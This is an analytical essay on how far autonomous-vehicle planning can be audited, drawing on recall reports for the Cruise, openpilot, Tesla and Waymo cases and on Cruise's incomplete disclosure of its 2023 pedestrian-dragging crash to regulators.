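On 23 March 2023, a driverless Cruise car ran into the back of a San Francisco city bus. The bus was articulated, with front and rear sections joined by a flexible coupling. Claims Journal (2023) reported moderate damage to the car and no injuries.

Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023) explains the error. As the bus pulled out of a stop ahead of the car, the software detected its front and rear sections. The bus then moved into the car's lane, and its rear section hid the front one. The software kept predicting the hidden front section's movement, and predicted that the rear section would follow it. When the bus slowed down, the software still predicted that it would keep moving with the traffic, so the car braked too late.

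The fault was therefore in prediction. The recall report mentions no response rule, threshold or cost weight, and it doesn't say whether the bad forecast came from a learned component. Exponent's December 2023 analysis describes Cruise's prediction system as an end-to-end deep learning model, but the assumption about the hidden section could have come from separate hand-written logic.

Cruise started investigating immediately and updated all its cars on 25 March, two days after the crash. It traced the fault to a software release of 12 January, so the cars had been driving with it for ten weeks. The recall covered 300 units. Judging by the version numbers, Cruise appears to have fixed the fault in a revision of its February release rather than returning to the software it used before the January release.

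Cruise's engineers located the fault quickly, but the report doesn't explain how they found it or what they changed. It describes the remedy only as a new release that prevents the same scenario from recurring, and the field for the cause of the defect reads "NR" (not reported). Even without those details, an outsider can judge that a simulated version of the crash would have been a reasonable test for the January release, because a bus pulling out of a stop and then braking is an everyday event in a city.

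### The first impact on 2 October

At about 9:29 pm on 2 October 2023, a Cruise car and a human-driven Nissan set off side by side from a traffic light at Market Street. A woman was crossing the road ahead of them against the pedestrian signal. She cleared the Cruise car's lane but paused in the Nissan's. The Nissan hit her without braking and threw her in front of the Cruise car. The Nissan's driver later fled.

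Exponent reconstructed the sequence from the car's data. Zero is the moment when the Cruise car hit her:

| Seconds | Cruise car's speed (mph) | Event |
|---|---|---|
| −2.9 | 17.6 | The Nissan hits the pedestrian at about 21.7 mph |
| −1.17 | 17.9 | She separates from the Nissan |
| −0.78 | 18.4 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane, 6.55 metres from the point of impact |
| −0.25 | 19.1 | The software starts braking and steering right |
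| 0 | 18.6 | The car hits her |
| 1.78 | 0 | The car stops |
| 1.83 | 0 | The car starts moving again |
| 8.8 | 0 | The car stops for good |

Exponent concludes that the car might have hit her even if the software had reacted to the Nissan's collision with her. That is hard to reconcile with Exponent's own calculation that the car could have avoided her by starting to brake as late as 0.78 seconds before impact, which was more than two seconds after the Nissan hit her.

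The software was tracking both the woman and the Nissan, and their predicted paths were consistent with a collision. But it checked only whether either would enter the Cruise car's path, and did not account for the possibility that the Nissan might hit her or for where she might land. Human drivers would probably not have reacted in time either, because Exponent estimates that they take two to three seconds just to react to an unexpected hazard at night.

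This gap is the part of the case most closely related to cost functions, since a planner could penalise driving alongside a likely crash. But Cruise blacked out most of the appendix's description of its planner, and the visible text doesn't mention a cost weight.

### Why the car pulled over

The Collision Detection Subsystem in Cruise's software chose what the car did after a collision. According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023), the choice depended on what the car had hit, where on the car the impact was and how severe it seemed. In many cases the car would pull over out of traffic, and in others it would stay where it was.

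According to Exponent, the subsystem first checked whether its combined sensor data exceeded a threshold that varied with the data, and it correctly registered a collision. It then sorted the object into one of two groups, either motor vehicles and other large objects, or vulnerable road users and other small objects. Anything it couldn't identify went into the second group. The software had classified the woman only intermittently since the Nissan hit her, but this did not affect the response. In this respect the design was more robust than Uber's in Tempe, where each change of class erased the pedestrian's tracking history.

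The subsystem then misidentified where the impact had occurred. It used the object's tracked position just before the collision to determine whether the impact was at the front, rear, left or right. The woman was lying face down, and the lidar sensors could detect only her raised leg, which was bent out towards the next lane. The track therefore didn't match her real position, and the subsystem recorded a side impact, although the front bumper had hit her and the left front wheel had then run over her.

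For a side impact, the software ordered an "outermost lane stop", which moves the car out of active traffic, instead of an emergency stop. The car was already in the outermost lane, so it didn't need to move. But Cruise's map mislabelled the edge of that lane, so the software determined that the car hadn't reached an acceptable place to stop. The car paused for less than a tenth of a second, then drove about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 mph with the woman underneath.

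A camera on the left side showed the pedestrian's feet and lower legs the whole time. The software briefly detected them but never classified or tracked them. It finally stopped the car because the left rear wheel was turning differently from the others, which it treated as a malfunction. According to people Quinn Emanuel interviewed, Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, said the next day that the car could otherwise have kept driving for up to 100 feet or a full block to find a safe place to stop.

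A perception error led the software to take the wrong branch of what appears to be a hand-written response rule, and a wrong map label then caused the car to move. The threshold worked as specified, and neither the recall report nor the visible parts of Exponent's analysis mention a cost weight. If the software had located the woman correctly, the same rule would have kept the car still.

Someone reading the rule could still have questioned it beforehand. A car that pulls over when it should stay put may drag someone, whereas the opposite error blocks a lane. The choice depended on a moment of tracking data about a person who had just disappeared from view. Staying put after any contact with a vulnerable road user would have removed that dependence but blocked more lanes. Exponent says an alert human driver would have noticed an impact and not driven on without investigating.

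### The recall and the repair

Cruise recalled all 950 of its driverless systems that had the subsystem. The production dates in the recall report run from 26 October 2021 to 26 October 2023, so the affected software had been in use for about two years.

The day after the crash, Cruise's engineering and safety teams asked whether the company should ground the fleet until it had a quick fix. Quinn Emanuel reports that Vogt and the chief operating officer decided the data didn't justify a grounding, and that Vogt called the crash an "edge case". The cars kept driving another three weeks while engineers searched old driving data and ran simulations to estimate how often the fault might recur.

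Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the fuller text of the same recall, states that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles on average. Cruise's cars had driven just over five million miles by then, so the expected number of such collisions was between 0.05 and 0.5. Cruise had either been unlucky or was underestimating the risk, and one event isn't enough to tell which.

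The remedy was an update to the Collision Detection Subsystem. Cruise said the car would have remained stationary on 2 October with the new software. It had already installed the update in its supervised test cars and promised to install it in the driverless fleet before that service resumed. The recall report doesn't specify whether the update improved the estimate of where an impact occurred, changed the response to side impacts or did something else.

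The recall report also leaves out the mislabelled map, which the public learned about from Exponent's analysis almost three months later. Someone who read only that report would have thought the car moved solely because it misjudged the impact, and would not have known to ask whether Cruise had corrected the label or how many other lane edges had the same error.

### What Cruise showed regulators

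At 3:45 am on 3 October, about six hours after the crash, Cruise's director of systems integrity told colleagues that the car had moved again, apparently with the pedestrian underneath. By 6:28 am, staff had a 45-second video from nine cameras that showed the car dragging the pedestrian. More than 100 employees had heard about the dragging before the first meetings with officials.

Staff could also explain why the car had moved. They discussed the question at 9:05 am, less than 12 hours after the crash, while preparing to brief NHTSA. Their notes record that the deputy general counsel considered this the "biggest issue candidly", and that an engineer proposed answering that the system had treated the crash as a minor collision, for which pulling over was the intended response. That answer summarises the rule fairly, although the notes attribute the misjudgement to remote assistance and Exponent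 traced it to the car's software.

Nobody gave NHTSA this explanation at the meeting. Cruise's plan was to play the video and wait for questions. The table gives what each authority received:

| Authority | First briefing, 3 October | Full video |
|---|---|---|
| NHTSA | 10:30 am, with a faulty video and no mention of dragging | Sent at 1:40 pm the same day |
| California DMV | 11:30 am, with no mention of dragging | Uploaded on 13 October |
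| California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) | About 12:30 pm by phone, with no mention of dragging | Sent on 19 October |
| City transport, police and fire officials | 3:30 pm, with a working video | Shown at the meeting |

At the NHTSA meeting, the video froze or went blank. During one showing, the engineer paused it after the first impact to take questions and never restarted it. NHTSA had emailed Cruise before the meeting to ask how the car had moved both before and after the impact.

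Cruise and the DMV disagree about how much of the video Cruise showed at their meeting. The DMV said the footage it saw ended at the first stop. Most of the Cruise staff present recalled playing the whole video, though with connection problems, but one shared the DMV's recollection. A forensic check of the engineer's computer was inconclusive. Both sides agree that Cruise did not mention the dragging.

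The CPUC, which licenses robotaxi passenger services, also disputes Cruise's account. In a sworn statement the agency filed (CPUC, 2023), its analyst said that Cruise had described the car on a call as stopping immediately and had not offered a video. The Cruise employee who made the call remembered offering one, and internal messages from before the dispute support this.

Cruise also left the dragging out of its first written report to NHTSA, whose rules required a description of events before, during and after the crash. A paralegal who didn't know about the dragging drafted the report, which Cruise filed at 2:37 pm on 3 October. The deputy general counsel, who had discussed the dragging that morning, was one of the people who had to approve the draft. In a second report, on 10 October, Cruise said there were no updates. It described the car "pulling the individual forward" only in its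 third report, on 3 November, after GM urged it to.

### Cruise's explanation

Quinn Emanuel interviewed 88 people and reviewed more than 205,000 documents. It concluded that Cruise had meant to disclose the dragging by letting the video "speak for itself", but that this plan failed at several meetings because of poor internet connections. It called the plan fundamentally flawed in any case, because a company should tell its regulators the material facts whether or not they ask.

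The review also blamed poor leadership, bad coordination and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators. Senior managers had been preoccupied with correcting news reports that blamed the Cruise car and left out the Nissan. Different employees attended different meetings, and some first learned of the dragging when they watched the video with officials. The chief legal officer said he was still unaware of it when he left the DMV meeting.

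Quinn Emanuel found no proof that anyone set out to mislead regulators, and thought it implausible that Cruise would send the full video to NHTSA while hiding it from the DMV. But several employees recalled hearing that colleagues were relieved the DMV hadn't noticed the dragging, and one remembered the phrase "we dodged a bullet". Cruise also kept telling reporters on 3 October that the car had stopped immediately after hitting the woman, hours after senior staff knew otherwise.

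The review has obvious limits. The law firm worked for Cruise and GM and did not interview the regulators. Smith (2024) noted in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)* that the review reveals almost nothing about GM's part in the events. According to SFist (2024), the CPUC nevertheless relied on the review and declined a request from San Francisco's transport agency for an independent investigation.

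The U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* reports that prosecutors charged the company with giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation. Cruise later accepted responsibility, an admission that fits badly with the innocent explanation. The prosecutors agree with Quinn Emanuel that technical difficulties kept NHTSA from seeing the dragging during the meeting, but the charge concerned the written report.

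### The penalties

The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023, saying that the car's behaviour raised doubts about how Cruise's vehicles respond to incidents with pedestrians and that Cruise had failed to disclose the pull-over. Cruise stopped driverless operations everywhere two days later.

The financial penalties were all for what Cruise had reported or withheld:

| Authority | Reason | Penalty |
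|---|---|---|
| CPUC | Withholding information for 15 days | $112,500 |
| NHTSA | Incomplete crash reports | $1.5 million |
| U.S. Attorney's Office | False report to NHTSA | $500,000 |

The CPUC fined Cruise $7,500 a day, the maximum it could impose, Claims Journal (2024) reported. Cruise had first offered $75,000. NHTSA's penalty came with a two-year consent order, which the agency could extend for a third year, according to the Products Liability Law Reporter. The order required a plan for better crash reporting. Cruise also had to report regularly on its operations and meet the agency every quarter, according to Transport Topics' *Cruise Penalized Over Incomplete Reports on Robotaxi Crash*. NHTSA says that Cruise, while reviewing its older reports, found four others that needed more detail, all about low-speed crashes without severe injuries.

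The criminal case ended in a deferred prosecution agreement, under which prosecutors can revive the charge if Cruise breaks the terms within three years. Cruise also had to set up a safety compliance programme and report on it annually.

### Reading the rule from outside

A rule that engineers can state in one sentence doesn't help regulators who are never told it, and telling them might not have been enough. Some Cruise employees recalled telling the DMV that the car had entered a "minimal risk condition", the DMV's own term for a state that a failing vehicle enters to reduce danger. On 19 October, Cruise wrote to the CPUC that the car had tried to reach this condition by pulling out of its lane. Both descriptions named the manoeuvre correctly but omitted that a woman was under the car while it happened.

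City officials who watched a working video noticed the car set off again and, without any technical explanation, asked whether it was moving with the woman underneath. Their experience suggests that the main obstacle on 3 October was access to the facts, not the difficulty of the software. The video didn't show why the car had moved. To understand that, the officials needed to know about the side-impact error and the map label, which were in Cruise's data.

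Exponent had that data but could not guarantee that it was complete or accurate, because Cruise had supplied it, much as Uber had supplied the software records for the Tempe investigation. The published version of Exponent's analysis is even less useful for checking the rule, because Cruise blacked out the tables in the section on how the car responds to collisions. A reader can see how this side impact led to this pull-over but can't look up which other collisions would lead to the same response. Smith points out that Cruise even redacted the number of its cameras.

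Before suspending Cruise's permit, the DMV mostly asked for video. Its conditions for giving the permit back were closer to an audit, requiring Cruise to supply a root cause analysis, show how it had tested and validated its changes, and assess whether the car's movement after its first stop had posed an unreasonable risk.

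## openpilot and Tesla: hand-written planning replaced by neural networks

The root cause analysis that the DMV wanted from Cruise is easier to write when the cause is a hand-written rule. Two driver-assistance systems in customers' cars have moved most of their planning from hand-written code into neural networks. One is openpilot, free software from comma.ai that owners run on a small camera device connected to an ordinary production car. The other is Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), whose code is closed. Drivers had to supervise both systems in the versions discussed here.

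### openpilot's speed planner

For several years, openpilot used a neural network to predict the path and speed a human would choose, and an optimiser with a cost function to turn that prediction into a trajectory the car could follow. The optimiser used model predictive control (MPC). It calculated the lowest-cost trajectory for the next few seconds, then recalculated after the car had followed the beginning of it.

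Drivers can choose between two modes. In Chill mode, openpilot keeps to the lane and adjusts its speed to the vehicle ahead, like ordinary adaptive cruise control. In Experimental mode, the network also influences the speed and can respond to traffic lights and stop signs.

comma's *Source code for selfdrive.controls.lib.longitudinal_planner*, from before the optimiser's removal, sets the cost weights afresh in every planning cycle. They depend on the driving style the owner has selected and on whether the driver is controlling the speed. As with Apollo, an auditor therefore needs to know which settings were active, as well as the list of weights.

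The same file contains fixed limits on how hard the car may accelerate in Chill mode:

| Speed | Maximum acceleration |
|---|---|
| Standstill | 1.6 m/s² |
| 36 km/h | 1.2 m/s² |
| 90 km/h | 0.8 m/s² |
| 144 km/h | 0.6 m/s² |

A second limit applies in bends. It is there to stop the car from speeding up when it loses track of the vehicle ahead partway round. With $a_y$ for the sideways acceleration and $a_{\text{total}}$ for a maximum that depends on speed, the forward acceleration may not exceed

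$$a_x = \sqrt{a_{\text{total}}^2 - a_y^2}$$

At 72 km/h the maximum total acceleration is 1.7 m/s². If the bend produces 1.5 m/s² of sideways acceleration, the car may accelerate forwards at no more than 0.8 m/s², and if it produces 1.7 m/s² or more, the car must not accelerate forwards at all.

This rule is easy to read, but a comment in the code warns that the calculation of $a_y$ is incorrect. The formula uses only the speed, the steering angle and two of the car's dimensions, so it leaves out tyre slip. The comment also says that anyone who corrects the formula should update the table of limits. Correcting only the formula would change how the car accelerates in bends, even though the limits stayed the same. An outside reader can learn this in a minute, which is an advantage of open code, but the developers evidently knew about the error and shipped the code anyway.

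In another comment, the developers explain that the software delays the forward collision warning until it has counted more than two predicted crashes because the radar is "glitchy". Like Uber's suppression of emergency braking, this delay guards against false alarms, but it holds back only the warning. It is also probably much shorter than Uber's, because the planner recalculates about 20 times a second.

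### Two repairs to the optimiser

The cost function penalised jerk, so each plan was smooth, but it did not penalise differences between one plan and the next. Because cars respond to commands with a delay, openpilot took its command from slightly later in the plan, where consecutive plans could differ sharply. As a result, passengers still felt jerk.

In version 0.8.11, comma added a cost for departing from the previously calculated acceleration. The term makes the ride smoother when sensor readings fluctuate. It also penalizes a sudden change of plan when the vehicle ahead really has braked, so its weight has to balance comfort against how quickly the car responds.

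The developers soon restricted this cost. A list of changes on GitHub (pd0wm, 2022) includes one that switches it off when the car is stopped, when openpilot isn't engaged or when the driver is pressing the accelerator. In those situations the previous plan is a poor guide to what the car should do next. A weight that was right on a moving motorway could be wrong at a traffic light, and the developers fixed this by adding conditions rather than changing the weight.

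In version 0.8.12, from December 2021, comma corrected the way openpilot stopped behind a stationary car. It braked early and hard, then crept forward and took more than 10 seconds to stop. The cause was the function that set the following distance. In simplified form, for a car moving at speed $v$ towards a stationary one, it was

$$d = a + bv + cv^2$$

The old version had a large $b$ and a small $c$. If $c$ is zero, the car's speed has to fall in proportion to the remaining gap, so its braking rate is $v/b$, which is highest at the start and decreases as the car slows. With an illustrative $b$ of 2 seconds, a car travelling at 10 m/s first brakes at 5 m/s² and is still moving at about 0.5 m/s six seconds later. If $b$ is zero, the braking rate is $1/(2c)$ at every speed. With $c$ at 0.2, the same car brakes at a steady 2.5 m/s² and stops in four seconds.

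comma reduced $b$ and greatly increased $c$, and the creeping disappeared in its simulations. The fault was foreseeable from the formula, by anyone who thought to solve it for a car approaching a queue. No change to a cost weight would have been as direct a repair, because the optimiser was correctly aiming for a badly shaped target.

comma also shortened the following distance at almost all speeds and compared the result with the median distance that its users kept when they drove themselves. That is a clear standard which outsiders can argue with, since human drivers may follow too closely.

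Tang and colleagues summarise a study of 235 openpilot bugs from this period, of which 25.95 per cent, or about 61, were in planning and control. More, 31.48 per cent or about 74, were in the code that connects openpilot to different car models. The figures combine the planner with the controls that carry out its decisions, so they don't show how many bugs involved a cost or a threshold. They also predate the removal of the optimisers, so they can't show whether that change reduced faults.

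### How the network took over

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 2016 | comma describes the idea of learning a driving simulator from data |
| 2021 | openpilot's models stop relying on lane lines and other hand-coded features |
| 0.9 series, 2022 to 2025 | The steering optimiser leaves the car but remains in the training process |
| August 2025 | Version 0.10 removes the optimisers for steering in both modes and for speed in Experimental mode |
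| March 2026 | Version 0.11 trains the driving network entirely in a learned simulator |

Most of this chronology comes from comma's *openpilot 0.11*. GitHub's *0.10.0 Release* gives 21 August as the release date of version 0.10, and an unofficial analysis, *comma.ai openpilot*, dates version 0.11 to March 2026.

comma's reason for the change was much like Baidu's reason for automating its tuning. According to *openpilot 0.10*, the optimiser "required careful tuning to be just the right amount of aggressive".

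By the 0.9 series, comma had taken the steering optimiser out of the car, but still used it during training to calculate the actions that the network learned to imitate. An auditor who inspected the software in the car would have found no steering costs, although a hand-tuned cost function had shaped the way the car steered. Version 0.10 removed the optimiser from training too.

The replacement is a world model, a network that predicts what the cameras will see next if the car moves in a given way. Goff, Hogan and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Drive from a World Model*, describe how comma uses it to train the much smaller network that drives the car:

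1. The world model receives two seconds of a recorded drive, as well as a short stretch from several seconds later.

2. The driving network chooses a steering action, and a simulator generates the view that would follow.

3. The world model works out what the car should do to end up where the human driver did. Because it knows the later part of the drive, it can calculate a way back even after the driving network has made a mistake.

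4. The driving network learns to predict those actions from the camera images alone, without the glimpse of the future.

People still choose numerical weights in this process. For example, the world model's training minimises a weighted sum of the errors in its predicted images and trajectory. But none of these weights sets how much delay the car should accept to leave more room for a cyclist. The network learns that trade-off from human driving.

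### Testing a planner without a formula

Goff and colleagues compared three versions of the driving network. The first was trained only on recorded drives, the second in a simulator that geometrically altered recorded images, and the third with the world model as its simulator.

| | Recorded drives only | Geometric simulator | World model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settled correctly in the lane | 5 of 24 | 24 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
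| Completed a lane change | 8 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| Average error against human trajectories | 0.361 | 0.369 | 0.394 |

The version that matched human trajectories most closely on recorded drives was by far the worst at driving. Small errors put it in positions that human drivers seldom get into, so it had no examples of how to recover. The choice of statistic therefore matters a lot when auditing a learned planner.

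comma then gave the two simulator-trained versions to a group of 500 users for about two months. Drivers had openpilot engaged for 48 per cent of the distance with the first version, over 47,047 trips, and 52 per cent with the second, over 40,026. This is evidence that people found the steering useful. It isn't a measure of safety, and the networks controlled only the steering, while a conventional cruise control set the speed.

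comma has been able to explain some faults in its learned planner. Before version 0.11, openpilot did not reliably reach a sensible speed on motorways in Experimental mode. comma traced this to the geometric simulator, which could show only small departures from the recorded speed, so the network saw few examples of a car speeding up or slowing down to the right one. The new simulator doesn't have that restriction. In comma's tests, the network started at various speeds on an empty motorway and settled at a suitable one much more confidently.

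The network was also weak at detecting stopped cars. During training, a filter had discarded 78 per cent of the low-speed images that might have helped the network learn to recognise a vehicle ahead. comma adjusted the filter, which lowered the figure to 52 per cent, and checked the result in 25 simulated approaches to a stopped car.

In both cases, engineers located a fault and repaired it, so Bagnell is too pessimistic when he describes people who can only add data and hope. But the engineers explained the faults in terms of the training process, which outsiders can't inspect in the same way. *comma.ai openpilot Codebase Analysis* (2026), an unofficial study of the public code, reports that the repository contains the finished networks but not the code that trains the world model. An outsider can run the new planner and observe its behaviour but can't repeat the repair.

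Some faults in training are also hard to anticipate. The geometric simulator left distortions in its images that depended on how far the car had strayed, and the driving network learned to steer by them. A network can do well in the simulator this way, but the distortions don't exist on the road. comma added noise to limit the information passed on from the images to about 700 bits, which it hoped was too little to carry the distortions.

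### The limits that remain

openpilot still has hand-written limits, but they do a different job from the old cost function. In version 0.11, Chill mode keeps a conventional policy for following the vehicle ahead. The network estimates where that vehicle is, and written rules set the speed.

The rest of the limits are in the panda, a separate microcontroller between comma's device and the car. According to the unofficial code analysis, the panda limits acceleration and how quickly the steering may change, with values for each car model. It blocks openpilot's commands as soon as the driver brakes or presses cancel, and stops transmitting if openpilot crashes.

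These limits are easy to test. *openpilot 0.11* describes the safety checks as threshold comparisons, so developers need to test only values near each boundary, which cut testing time by 31 per cent. They also plant errors in the safety code to see whether the tests catch them, and a full round now takes 30 seconds instead of 45 minutes. Developers can't limit tests of a driving network to boundary values, because they don't know where its decisions change.

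comma relies heavily on this separation. In *Understanding the openpilot Safety Model*, the company states that none of openpilot's functional safety depends on the neural network, so people are free to experiment with the models. Its argument is that in a car with a supervising driver, "doing nothing is always a safe option".

That holds only under a narrow definition of safety. The panda can prevent a sudden swerve that the driver has no time to correct. It can't make the car brake for a pedestrian the network has missed, and comma tells drivers never to rely on the car to take an action. As in Tempe, avoiding a collision then depends on the person behind the wheel paying attention. So the auditable part of openpilot limits how abruptly the car can carry out the network's bad decisions.

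The rule for the vehicle ahead may matter more for avoiding collisions. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Lao Siji*, adapted a recent openpilot network to follow routes through simulated city scenes, which the original wasn't designed to do. They kept a hand-written speed layer that always picks the lowest of three speeds, one for cruising, one for the curve ahead and one for the vehicle in front:

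| Failures in 433 scenes | All failures | Front collisions | Left the road or route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original network with the speed layer | 247 | 38 | 132 |
| Adapted network with the speed layer | 35 | 15 | 16 |
| Adapted network without the limit for the vehicle in front | 103 | 76 | 19 |

Removing one readable rule multiplied front collisions by five. This shows how much an explicit limit can contribute to a mostly learned system, and how easily an experimenter can measure that contribution by switching the limit off. Openpilot as shipped might not do as badly without the rule, because Gao and colleagues deliberately trained their network only to steer, not to slow down, so it had to depend on the rule.

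The speed layer acts as a set of thresholds because it never weighs the three speeds against each other. It works only if the network has located the other vehicle correctly.

Gao and colleagues' other changes are much harder to interpret. The final training moved the network's existing parameters by 3.9 per cent from comma's values. Together with added inputs for the route, this cut the failures from 247 to 35. A reader could work out what a larger $c$ would do in the following-distance formula, but nobody could predict the effect of the 3.9 per cent change by inspecting the parameters.

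### Tesla's rolling stop

Tesla also started with an explicit planner. At its AI Days in 2021 and 2022, the company described software that generated candidate trajectories and scored them with explicit costs, such as comfort. By 2022 some of the scores came from neural networks, including an estimate of how likely the driver was to intervene. Tesla didn't publish the code, so outsiders knew what kinds of things the planner penalised but couldn't calculate a score.

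For a time, Tesla's cars also had two planners. Version 11 of FSD Beta extended the newer one to motorways, where it replaced software that was more than four years old and built for simple manoeuvres within lanes, according to Tesla's release notes as copied in Not Tesla App's *FSD Beta v11 Release Notes*. Before then, an investigator would have needed to know what sort of road the car was on to tell which planner had been driving.

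The clearest public view of a rule inside FSD comes from a recall. In October 2020, Tesla introduced a "rolling stop", which let cars pass through a junction with stop signs on every side without stopping. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022) lists seven conditions, all of which had to hold:

1. The driver had enabled the function in the FSD settings.
2. The car was approaching an all-way stop.
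3. It was travelling below 5.6 mph (9 km/h).
4. The software detected no relevant moving cars near the junction.
5. It detected no relevant pedestrians or cyclists near the junction.
6. Visibility was sufficient on the approach.
7. Every road into the junction had a speed limit of 30 mph or less.

If any condition failed, the car came to a complete stop.

Tesla met NHTSA on 10 and 19 January 2022 to discuss the function and its operating parameters. On 20 January, the day after the second meeting, Tesla decided to recall 53,822 vehicles and planned to disable the function through a software update starting in early February. The report describes the decision as voluntary. Tesla knew of no crashes or injuries connected with the function.

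The first two audit questions are easy to answer here. The software worked as its designers intended, and according to the report, 100 per cent of the recalled cars had the defect. The function's name and conditions make it obvious that the cars would roll through stop signs, so nobody needed a crash to discover it. A regulator could object to the behaviour without understanding any trade-off between weights.

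However, the list is incomplete. Nobody outside Tesla could tell what made another car "relevant" or how much visibility was "sufficient", and three of the seven conditions depended on what the cameras and networks detected. The fifth condition, for example, would have been met if the software had missed a cyclist. The report gives enough information to judge whether the function should exist, but not how safely it would have worked.

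Switching off the function removed the rule, but it didn't guarantee that cars would always stop. Tesla recalled FSD again in February 2023, and the problems NHTSA listed included cars entering junctions with stop signs without stopping completely. A car can fail to stop for many other reasons, such as misjudging the position of the line. Deleting a rule is the most reliable repair if the rule is the only source of the behaviour.

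### After version 12

Tesla says it replaced hand-written code with neural networks in version 12, which reached customers in 2024. If a network trained on human driving learned to roll through stop signs, engineers could not fix it by deleting a seven-part rule. They could remove examples of rolling stops from the training data and retrain the network, or add a separate rule that forces a stop. A regulator could easily read the added rule, but would have to judge from tests whether retraining had removed the behavior and whether it had changed anything else.

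NHTSA's later investigations started from how the cars behaved. In October 2024, the agency opened an investigation into crashes in poor visibility, one of which killed a pedestrian. It asked whether FSD could detect reduced visibility and respond appropriately, and what Tesla's updates had changed. A year later, it opened another into cars that drove through red lights or entered lanes meant for oncoming traffic.

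Such descriptions can show that something is wrong, but they don't locate the fault in the sense of the first audit question. For a crash in fog, locating it would mean determining whether the network failed to detect the hazard or detected it and set a bad speed. A network that turns images directly into driving commands may have no internal boundary between detecting hazards and setting speed. Engineers can add outputs that show what the network has detected, as openpilot does for lane lines and vehicles, but comma uses most of these only for display. Such an output can show a pedestrian in the right place while the part of the network that steers relies on other information. Look's experiments with UniAD had the same difficulty, even with full access to a simulator.

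A filing about a learned planner could still explain the mechanism behind a behaviour. comma's account of the motorway speeds shows what such a filing might contain. It identifies a gap in the training data, explains how the gap caused the behaviour and describes a test of the fix. A regulator would then need to ask about data and simulators as well as thresholds.

### The case for learned planning

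Advocates of learned planning reply that any one hand-written rule may be clear, but no one person can understand a whole planner with hundreds of thousands of lines and many interacting exceptions. Goff and colleagues add that hand-written systems need a lot of engineering effort to handle the complexity of real roads. If nobody can work out what the rules imply together, advocates say, it is better to judge the car by how it behaves.

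The earlier cases give this argument some support, since nobody had worked out what Uber's rules implied together, and Apollo has too many settings to search blindly. But in both cases, people could usually say afterwards which rule or number had contributed to a failure. The argument is therefore much stronger about the difficulty of understanding these planners in advance than about the difficulty of explaining their failures afterwards.

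Advocates propose two kinds of evidence in place of reading the code. One is statistical. A large fleet can show how often a new version crashes or needs the driver to intervene, whatever is inside it. This works well for common faults. For rare ones, it needs enormous distances. If a dangerous fault occurs on average $\lambda$ times per mile, the chance of seeing none in $n$ miles is

$$P(\text{none}) = e^{-\lambda n}$$

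To be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below $\lambda$ per mile, a fleet must drive about $3/\lambda$ miles without a case. Ruling out even the higher of Cruise's estimated rates for a crash like the one on 2 October, one every 10 million miles, would take 30 million miles. Tesla's fleet can cover that distance quickly, but a company with a few hundred cars can't. Strictly, the count also restarts whenever engineers retrain the network, because any part of its behaviour might have changed. Supervising drivers also prevent many of the crashes that would reveal a fault.

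The other kind of evidence is replay, in which engineers feed a recorded incident to the new software. The recording stops being valid as soon as the car acts differently. If the new version brakes earlier, the cameras would see a different view, and the driver behind might react. Goff and colleagues report that geometric simulation is typically limited to shifts of less than four metres and assumes that the rest of the scene doesn't respond. World models can generate larger departures from the recording, but then the evidence about one learned system comes from another. When comma commanded a sideways shift of half a metre, the world model in the 2025 paper produced only part of it.

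Uber's replay of the Tempe crash had similar limits even though Uber's rules were explicit, so advocates can fairly say that hand-written planners need these tests too. But Uber could also list the rules it had changed. When a planner has readable rules, the tests check an explanation that already exists, while for a neural network they may be most of the available evidence.

### What changed besides the planner

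Comparing Tesla before and after version 12 can't isolate the effect of the networks, because the rolling stop was a deliberate function. Whatever kind of planner a company uses, it can describe a function it designed far more easily than an unexpected failure. A fairer comparison would be between unexpected failures of the old and new planners.

The rolling-stop recall covered 53,822 cars. FSD has since spread to far more, which produces more incidents and more varied ones. NHTSA's crash-reporting rules also now alert it to incidents it might never have heard about in 2020. More investigations after version 12 therefore don't necessarily mean that the software became worse or that its faults became harder to find.

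A readable rule gives a company something precise to disclose, but the company can still describe it vaguely, so candour matters at least as much as architecture. Tesla's 2022 report is specific about speeds and conditions, but the company wrote it after two meetings about those parameters. Cruise had an explicit rule for responding to collisions, yet it left the map error that set the car moving out of its recall report.

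openpilot allows a closer comparison, because a driver can switch the same car between written rules for speed in Chill mode and learned ones in Experimental mode. comma reports in *openpilot 0.11* that users of its test version now prefer Experimental mode. To compare the two for safety, or for how quickly engineers can explain a fault, comma would need to record incidents by mode and account for the fact that drivers choose where to use each one.

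## Waymo's 2024 utility pole recall: a damage score set too low

Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, also combines neural networks with explicit checks, but its cars have no driver on board to correct a mistake. In June 2024 it recalled its whole driverless fleet after one car hit a utility pole. The recall report mentions a low "damage score", which sounds like a badly chosen number in a cost function. Of the recalls discussed so far, this one points most directly to such a number, but Waymo did not disclose whether an engineer had chosen it.

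### The crash in the alley

On 21 May 2024, an empty Waymo car in Phoenix, Arizona, was on its way to pick up a passenger when it tried to pull over in an alley and hit a pole at 8 mph. The crash damaged the car but hurt nobody. *Waymo updates software after robotaxi drives into telephone pole* (Wessling, 2024) describes an alley with wooden poles along both sides, level with the road rather than on a kerb, and yellow stripes marking the path for vehicles.

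The recall covered 672 vehicles. In Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), the company lists four conditions that all had to hold for such a collision:

1. A pole or similar permanent object stood inside the road's boundaries, and the map had no hard road edge separating it from the surface the car could drive on.
2. The perception system had given the object a low damage score.
3. The object was in the car's intended path, for example because the car was pulling over beside it.
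4. Nothing else near the pole would have made the car react and keep away.

These conditions help explain how the fault could go unnoticed, even though the recalled software dates back as far as March 2022. On an ordinary street, poles stand behind a kerb, which the map would presumably record as a hard edge, so the car would keep away from them whatever their scores. Waymo's cars may therefore have given many poles low scores without incident. The fourth condition also implies that a rubbish bin next to the pole could have prevented the crash.

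The missing road edge was probably easier to foresee than the low score. Waymo says the map repair ensures that the map "meets Waymo specifications" near poles by including a hard edge. That wording suggests that the specifications already required one. If so, a program that compared pole positions with the mapped road edges could have flagged the alley before a car drove down it.

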